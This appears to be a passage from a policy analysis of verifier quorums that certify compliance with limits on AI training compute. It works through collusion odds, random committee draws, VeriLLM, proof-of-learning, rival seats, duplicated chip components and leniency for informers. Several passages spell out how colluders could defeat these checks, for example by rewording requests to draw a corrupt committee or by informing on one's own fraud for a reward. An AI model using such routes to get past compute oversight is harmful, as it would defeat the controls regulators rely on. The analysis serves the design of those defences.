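A pattern of false approvals can rule out some innocent explanations. If an honest verifier has a 5% chance of approving any one false claim, its chance of approving five out of five unrelated ones is about one in 3.2 million. A verifier that signed all five could hardly blame ordinary carelessness. It could still argue that the same prover deceived it each time or that the same hardware flaw affected every check, in which case the errors would not be independent. Messages, payments or a confession would be stronger evidence of collusion.

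It may also be unclear whether the prover's government was involved, or whether a cloud company knew what its customer was doing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring host governments and cloud companies to report violations, since they are likely to notice them sooner than an international verifier. If one of them reports a violation, suspicion falls on the party it names, but if it stays silent, it comes under suspicion itself.

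A similar duty to report could apply to quorum members who refuse to sign, since they may be the first to know that something is wrong. But silence is weak evidence of guilt if a member had no realistic way to discover the violation. A guilty member could also protect itself by reporting its partners first.

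## Quorum designs that make collusion harder

Inspectors can trace a false certificate only after a quorum has issued it. Designers can also make false certificates harder to obtain, for example by drawing verifiers at random, giving seats to the prover's rivals or rewarding colluders who confess. These designs change different terms in the collusion calculation. Nobody yet uses them to enforce limits on AI training. The two protocols described in most detail are research prototypes that check AI answers and small training runs, so any claim about how they would work in a compute quorum is an inference.

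### Drawing verifiers at random

If the same five verifiers judge every claim, a prover has to corrupt three of them only once. Drawing a new committee for each claim from a larger pool makes the result of a bribe uncertain. Suppose the pool has 20 candidates, six of them corrupt. There are 15,504 possible committees of five, and the number with at least three corrupt members is

C(6,3) × C(14,2) + C(6,4) × C(14,1) + C(6,5) = 1,820 + 210 + 6 = 2,036,

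where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b members from a. The corrupt members therefore have a 13.1% chance of controlling a 3-of-5 committee. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, give the general formula for a network that checks the answers of AI models. The table applies it to other cases.

| Corrupt candidates out of 20 | Control of a 3-of-5 committee | Control of a 4-of-5 committee | Control of a 5-of-5 committee |
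|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 13.1% | 1.4% | 0.04% |
| 8 | 29.6% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 50% | 15.2% | 1.6% |

Drawing the committee at random reduces the prover's expected gain from collusion and makes it riskier to look for partners. To have an even chance of controlling a 3-of-5 committee, a prover has to corrupt ten candidates. If each approach carries the baseline's 5.27% risk of exposure, the total risk is 42% for ten approaches, compared with 15% for three.

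This protection disappears if the prover learns the members' names well before they sign, because it can wait for the draw and then bribe three of the five. In VeriLLM, requests look the same to an operator whether its machine is answering a user or checking another machine, though operators who compared their requests could probably still work out which were checks. An inspector sent to a warehouse knows the visit is a check, so for physical checks a designer can do little more than announce the site at short notice.

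The prover also has to commit to its claim before the committee is drawn, or it could cheat only when the committee was favourable. VeriLLM seems open to a version of this problem because a central scheduler derives each committee from the text of the request and a secret key. A scheduler that colluded with a customer could reword a request until it produced a corrupt committee, which would take about eight attempts on average if each committee had a 13.1% chance of being corrupt. Adding a random number that nobody knows until the request is final would prevent this.

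How well the draw works also depends on how often the prover has to lie. To falsify weekly certificates throughout a 100-day training run, the prover would need about 15 corrupt committees in a row, which is practically impossible when each draw has a 13.1% chance of producing one. A false registry entry needs only one corrupt committee, and a prover with six corrupt candidates has a 51% chance of drawing one within five tries if failed attempts carry no penalty.

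Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest giving each chip buyer a random selection of devices, so that someone who had compromised a batch in the factory could not arrange to buy it.

All these calculations assume a large pool of independent candidates. A treaty among five major states would not have one, and 20 auditors owned by three parent companies count as only three independent candidates.

### When one honest verifier is enough

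VeriLLM is designed for networks in which strangers' computers run language models for a fee. The operator that answers a request, called the prover, could save money by secretly using a smaller model. Several verifiers check the answer, and each must commit to its work before anyone knows which parts will be examined.

1. The prover answers the request and signs a fingerprint of the intermediate numbers that the model computed.
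2. Each verifier runs the same model on the request and the answer, then posts a fingerprint of its own intermediate numbers. It has not yet seen the prover's numbers.
3. The verifier receives the prover's numbers, compares them with its own and posts a sealed verdict that others cannot copy.
4. A random draw selects some positions. Each verifier reveals its numbers at those positions and proves that they belong to its fingerprint.
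5. The verifiers unseal their verdicts and the majority decides. A verifier whose numbers are wrong loses part of a deposit.

A verifier with 10% of its numbers wrong would pass 44 random checks less than 1% of the time.

Checking an answer takes much less computation than producing it, because a language model has to write one word or part of a word at a time, while a verifier already has the full text and can process it in a single pass. Wang and colleagues estimate that checking takes about 1% of the computation needed to produce the answer, and report 0.78% in tests with a seven-billion-parameter model. Their timings suggest a higher figure. Requests took 1,372 milliseconds on average, of which the verifiers' recomputation took 33 milliseconds, or 2.4%, and verification as a whole took 3.5%. Because the verifiers work in parallel, they also do more computation in total than the elapsed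 time suggests.

This procedure works well against verifiers who sign without checking, so a coalition can no longer count on them for some of its signatures. It does much less against colluders, who can agree on false numbers in private before they post their fingerprints. Their numbers will then match at every position. VeriLLM also fines verifiers who disagree with the majority, so if colluders hold the majority, the honest members would be fined.

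#### Appeals

In principle, a single honest verifier on a committee can overturn a false result even if the other members outvote it. It can submit a mathematical proof of the error, which the network's software checks without relying on any other verifier, or it can demand a second vote by a larger committee.

Mathematical proof may not be practical, however, because Wang and colleagues say such proofs take several orders of magnitude more computation than running the model. The second vote takes less computation but needs an honest majority across the whole pool. Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about their assumptions. Their main argument assumes an honest majority in the pool, while their discussion of collusion assumes one honest verifier per task.

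In the example with six corrupt candidates out of 20, the chance that all five committee members are corrupt is 0.04%, or one in 2,584. Suppose that whenever the first committee has an honest member, someone appeals to a second committee of nine. Corrupt members control the second committee 3.8% of the time, so a false claim passes about 0.5% of the time, compared with 13.1% without appeals.

That figure assumes that only honest verifiers appeal. If a dishonest prover also appeals whenever it loses, its chance of success rises to about 3.8%. Wang and colleagues discourage this with a fee. In their example, a prover earns 6 units for an accepted answer, loses 2 for a rejected one and loses 10 if it appeals and fails. At a 3.8% chance of success, a dishonest appeal is worthwhile only if the prover values approval at more than about 200 units. The fee should therefore deter a prover that wants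 only the ordinary reward of 6, but it may not deter one hiding a valuable training run.

Wang and colleagues provide for a second vote when the first committee has no majority, or when the prover or a verifier disputes the result. This appeal system fails if the prover is dishonest and all five selected verifiers are corrupt, because none of them has a reason to dispute a false approval. The certificate stands, and all six collect their rewards. Catching the false approval would require random re-inspection by outsiders.

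The second vote also needs a larger committee when the honest majority is narrow. Using a deliberately cautious formula, Wang and colleagues calculate that an error rate below 1% requires about 59 members if 70% of the pool is honest and about 231 if 60% is. Few compute quorums would have that many qualified verifiers.

VeriLLM's prototype ran on ten machines. Removing the random draw made collusion 6.4 times as likely to succeed, but one party acting alone could carry out any of the four attacks that Wang and colleagues introduced. VeriLLM also requires verifiers to hold the model they are checking. If each holder had a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 10% with five holders and 33% with a pool of 20. An AI company might accept this risk for a model it has already published, but not for its most valuable one.

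### Repeating parts of a training run

Most proposed limits concern training rather than individual answers. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. The prover divides the run into stages and publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights after each one. Random choices during training follow a fixed seed, so anyone who repeats a stage should get the same weights. Verifiers then select some stages at random, ask for the weights before and after each one, and train those stages again.

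The aim is to make cheating unprofitable rather than impossible. But if cheating is never profitable, provers stop doing it, and a verifier can then save money by approving everything unchecked. Zhao and colleagues prove that if verifiers report only "success" or "fail" and checking costs anything, no system of payments makes it stable for everyone to be honest all the time.

One design gives verifiers something to find even when the prover is honest. The prover trains some stages, called flags, with one of two alternative seeds, which does not harm the model. Verifiers earn money by reporting which alternative the prover used. In the experiments, 20% of stages were flags.

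#### How many colluders the protocol tolerates

Zhao and colleagues define an (N_p, N_v)-collusion as one in which up to N_p provers and N_v verifiers may work together while everyone else is honest. With five verifiers and a quorum of three, their results cover up to two colluding verifiers.

A cheating prover can pretend that a false stage is a flag. An honest verifier finds that the ordinary seed does not fit, so it tests one of the two alternatives and, if that does not fit either, assumes that the prover used the other. Its report is therefore equally likely to name either alternative. The prover escapes if at least three of the five reports name the alternative it claims to have used. This happens half the time when all the verifiers are honest, and more often when some collude, because a colluding verifier's report always matches the prover's claim.

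Let κ be the chance of catching a false stage that the verifiers check. If a fraction d of all stages is false and the verifiers check α of them, the prover passes with a probability of at most

(1 − κ × d)^α.

The table applies this to a prover that cheats in 10% of stages when the verifiers check 50.

| Verifiers colluding with the prover | Chance of catching a false stage when checked | Chance that the prover passes |
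|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8% |
| 1 | 31% | 20% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 53% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% |

The verifiers would have to check 60% more stages to make up for one colluder and four times as many to make up for two. If three colluded, no amount of checking would be enough.

Honest verifiers could do much better if they also tested the second alternative. All three honest members would then report a false stage as invalid, which is enough to reject it even if the other two collude. Zhao and colleagues leave out this test because a verifier that expects cheating to be rare would not want to pay for it. A regulator could pay for the test or require it.

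#### Cost and limits

Checking 50 out of 1,000 stages took each verifier 6.1% of the original training time, or about 31% for all five combined. If the same proportions held for a training run of 10^25 operations, the verifiers would together perform about 3 × 10^24. That exceeds the lowest threshold among the proposed bans, so the verifiers would need a large data centre of their own. Zhao and colleagues tested the protocol only on small image-recognition models, on one computer.

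They also assume that provers mainly want the payment for training. Someone who wanted a forbidden model might accept a much higher risk of losing that payment. For such cases, they calculate how much cheating could go unnoticed. If honest verifiers check 50 of 1,000 stages, a prover that cheats in more than 184 stages would pass at most 1% of the time. But the protocol covers only the run that the prover has declared, so it cannot reveal a second run on other chips.

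### Seats for rivals

A verifier that would be harmed by a false certificate is harder to bribe than one that only wants money. Let L be the loss a member would suffer if the collusion succeeded. Its share of the prize has to cover this loss as well as the risk of punishment, so it joins only if its share is at least

L + [p_K/(1 − p_K)] × F.

In the baseline, the second term is $23.8 billion. A rival of the prover that would lose $50 billion from a false certificate would need $73.8 billion to join. A coalition of three that includes this rival and can make side payments would need a prize of $121.5 billion instead of $71.5 billion.

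Including a rival in the quorum doesn't make collusion harder if the colluding members can reach the signing threshold without it. In a 3-of-5 quorum with two rivals, the other three members can sign a certificate on their own. Rivals are part of every possible coalition only if they hold at least three of the five seats, which is enough to block a decision. Requiring a signature from each bloc on every certificate would achieve the same with fewer rival seats, but it would give each bloc a veto.

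Random assignment can also take rivalry into account. Suppose the 20 candidates are eight from bloc A, eight from bloc B and four neutrals, and all six corrupt candidates come from bloc A. An ordinary draw gives the corrupt candidates control of a 3-of-5 committee 13.1% of the time. If each committee must have two members from each bloc and one neutral, the corrupt candidates can hold at most two seats.

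#### Duplicated components

Aarne and Petrie suggest using rivalry between two blocs in flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each bloc would design and make its own version of the processor that enforces the rules, and every device would contain both. If the two processors' outputs differed, the device would lock. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless unless the other had a matching flaw. The part that compares the outputs would also need protection, perhaps from two nested tamper-resistant enclosures, one made by each bloc.

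In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, duplicating the processor might raise the cost of the security features from 5% to 10%. Duplication works best with two blocs. It would also let either bloc lock its rival's chips by making its own processor disagree. A mistake in the shared specification would affect both processors.

A cheaper alternative is for each bloc to build the enclosures for the other's chips, because each wants an enclosure that its rival cannot open. Aarne and Petrie advise against having the blocs build each other's processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in a processor and later use it to restrict its rival's chips.

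#### Mutual inspection

Rivals can also inspect one shared design. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring the designers to justify every choice to one another, which would make it harder to hide a weakness. As a warning, they mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think the enclosure in particular may need a new joint design, because inspectors can check software and a chip's logical design after the fact more easily than its physical defences.

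Inspection would continue in the factories. Each major bloc could keep a representative on site, and manufacturing machines could require authorisation from the international body before producing a different chip design. Someone other than the manufacturer would test the finished processors.

Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that rival states have jointly verified and that can run computations without revealing private data. It could repeat parts of a training run without giving the verifiers the model's weights. They judge that rules for computation in data centres are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort. A coalition would have good reason to target the shared data centre, because many other checks would depend on it.

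#### When rivals agree

Rivals in a quorum protect against collusion only while their interests diverge. For example, two blocs that both want to stay ahead of everyone else might secretly agree to approve each other's forbidden training runs. Each would lose from the other's violation but gain from its own, so L would shrink or even become negative. The agreement would harm third countries. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that these countries can trust duplicated components only if the blocs do not collude. Giving them seats in the quorum would help if they had enough votes to block a decision.

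### Immunity and rewards for informers

A designer can also try to turn colluders against one another. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes leniency programmes as a race in which the first conspirator to confess gets immunity and the others face severe sanctions. In the United States, the first company to confess to a cartel is safe from criminal prosecution.

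In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, received full immunity and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco received reductions that depended on when and how much they cooperated. The cartel had lasted a long time, so the case is better evidence that leniency produces confessions than that it prevents collusion. Peru's leniency applications are also weak evidence of prevention, because nobody knows how many cartels never formed.

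#### Why a colluder might confess

In the earlier case, three colluders with $20 million each to lose break even on a prize of $10.6 million at a 15% chance of exposure. With twice that prize, each expects to gain $3 million by staying silent if the others do too. Confessing would cost a member $20 million without leniency, but only the expected $3 million gain with immunity.

Each member now has to worry that a partner will confess first. If it puts that chance at s, staying silent is worth

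(1 − s) × $3 million − s × $20 million,

which is negative when s is above 13%. Even slight distrust can therefore make confession the better choice.

Immunity alone does not raise the break-even prize for members who trust one another completely, because confessing gains them nothing. If the first to confess also received a $5 million reward, each member would need to expect at least that much from staying silent, and the break-even prize would rise from $10.6 million to $28.2 million. Idowu and colleagues cite US experience suggesting that paying informers a share of the fines can substantially increase the number of high-quality tips.

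Large rewards also tempt people to join a plot in order to report it, or to invent one. Joining a plot to report it is useful because it makes every offer to collude more suspicious. To guard against invented plots, informers should have to provide evidence that others can check.

Another measure from cartel enforcement could make confessions easier to use. Some public tenders require each bidder to declare that it has not consulted its competitors. Idowu and colleagues note that prosecutors need less evidence when a bidder has made a false declaration. Verifiers could sign a similar statement about their findings. It would have to say which discussions were allowed.

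#### States and anonymous operators

Leniency is harder to offer to a state, because no court can guarantee that the other parties to a treaty will not retaliate. A state that confesses may also still have a model that it trained illegally, so immunity would need to depend on giving up the model or accepting inspections. Rewards and protection for individual officials may be more realistic, but an official who informs on a government might have to leave the country.

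Anonymous operators, such as those in some blockchain networks, have a different reason to ignore leniency. They can lose only their deposits, so immunity is worth no more than the deposit. They can also escape a sanction by abandoning one identity and creating another. VeriLLM limits this by making operators wait before withdrawing their deposits. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI agents, whose developers could escape a sanction by releasing a slightly altered copy under a new name.

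Rewards for informing can also backfire if one operator secretly controls several identities. Suppose it has three seats in a quorum, each with a deposit of $1 million. It could sign a false certificate with all three, then use one identity to inform on the other two. If the reward is more than $2 million, the operator profits by reporting its own fraud. The reward must therefore be less than the total the other colluders lose.

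### Higher thresholds and vetoes

A higher K makes approval harder to buy, but it also lets members block approval more easily. A member can do so by falling ill, asking for more documents or claiming to have doubts, so deliberate obstruction is difficult to distinguish from caution and probably less likely to be punished than a false signature.

The table uses illustrative figures to show what this could mean for five verifiers who each have $20 million to lose. It assumes that a coalition has a 15% chance of exposure if it certifies something false and a 5% chance if it blocks an honest certificate. In both cases, an exposed coalition loses its gains.

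| Rule | Break-even prize for false approval | Break-even prize for blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | $10.6 million | $3.2 million |
| 4-of-5 | $14.1 million | $2.1 million |
| 5-of-5 | $17.6 million | $1.1 million |

Moving from a 3-of-5 to a 5-of-5 quorum raises the price of false approval by two-thirds and cuts the price of blocking by two-thirds. If a data centre loses $1 million each day it waits for a certificate, one member of a 5-of-5 quorum could profitably demand money after little more than a day. A competitor of the prover might also pay a member to delay the certificate.

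Even a simple majority allows extortion when there are few members. In an example from Aarne and Petrie, three states approve extensions of the rules on AI chips, and any two can refuse to sign until the third meets their demands.

Deadlines can reduce the damage from silent members. In the protocol by Zhao and colleagues, verifiers that do not respond lose money. A quorum could also replace a silent member with another candidate drawn at random. But penalties should not apply to a member that refuses to sign and gives its reasons, because they would pressure honest members to sign.

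A quorum can also require more members to approve a claim than to question it. For example, it might require three of five signatures for a certificate but let any one member demand a new inspection. A dishonest member could then delay a certificate but not block it permanently, and would have to pay for any inspection that found nothing wrong. The fee needs to be low enough that a small verifier can afford to object when it has good reason.

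### Cost, secrecy and readiness

The table compares the designs as they might apply to AI compute.

| Design | What it changes in the calculation | Main cost | Loss of secrecy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Lowers the expected prize and adds members to corrupt | A large pool of qualified verifiers | More people may need access to sites or models | Needs only a rule change if the pool exists |
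| Commitment and appeals | Removes idle signers and lets one member force a second vote | About 1% to 3.5% of the time per answer, plus appeals | Verifiers hold the model and see the requests | Ten-machine prototype for AI answers |
| Repeated training stages | Raises the chance of detection while fewer than K verifiers collude | About 6% of training time per verifier | Verifiers see the training data and some of the weights | Tested on small image models |
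| Duplicated components | Makes a rival's cooperation necessary | Perhaps twice the security overhead | Blocs share a specification | Design only |
| Mutual inspection | Raises the chance of detection | Permanent inspectors and a shared data centre | Rivals enter sensitive sites | Perhaps five years of serious effort for data centres |
| Leniency and rewards | Raises the chance that a member confesses | Reduced sanctions and payments to informers | Informers may reveal confidential material | Established for cartels, but not for compute verifiers |
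| Higher threshold | Raises K | Delays and easier extortion | Little by itself | Needs only a rule change |

How soon a quorum could use these designs also depends on who its members are. A national regulator with a long list of approved auditors could introduce random assignment, leniency and a 4-of-5 rule without any new technology. A treaty between two blocs would have too few independent verifiers for a random draw and no court to grant immunity. It would have to rely mainly on duplicated components and mutual inspection, which would take years to develop.
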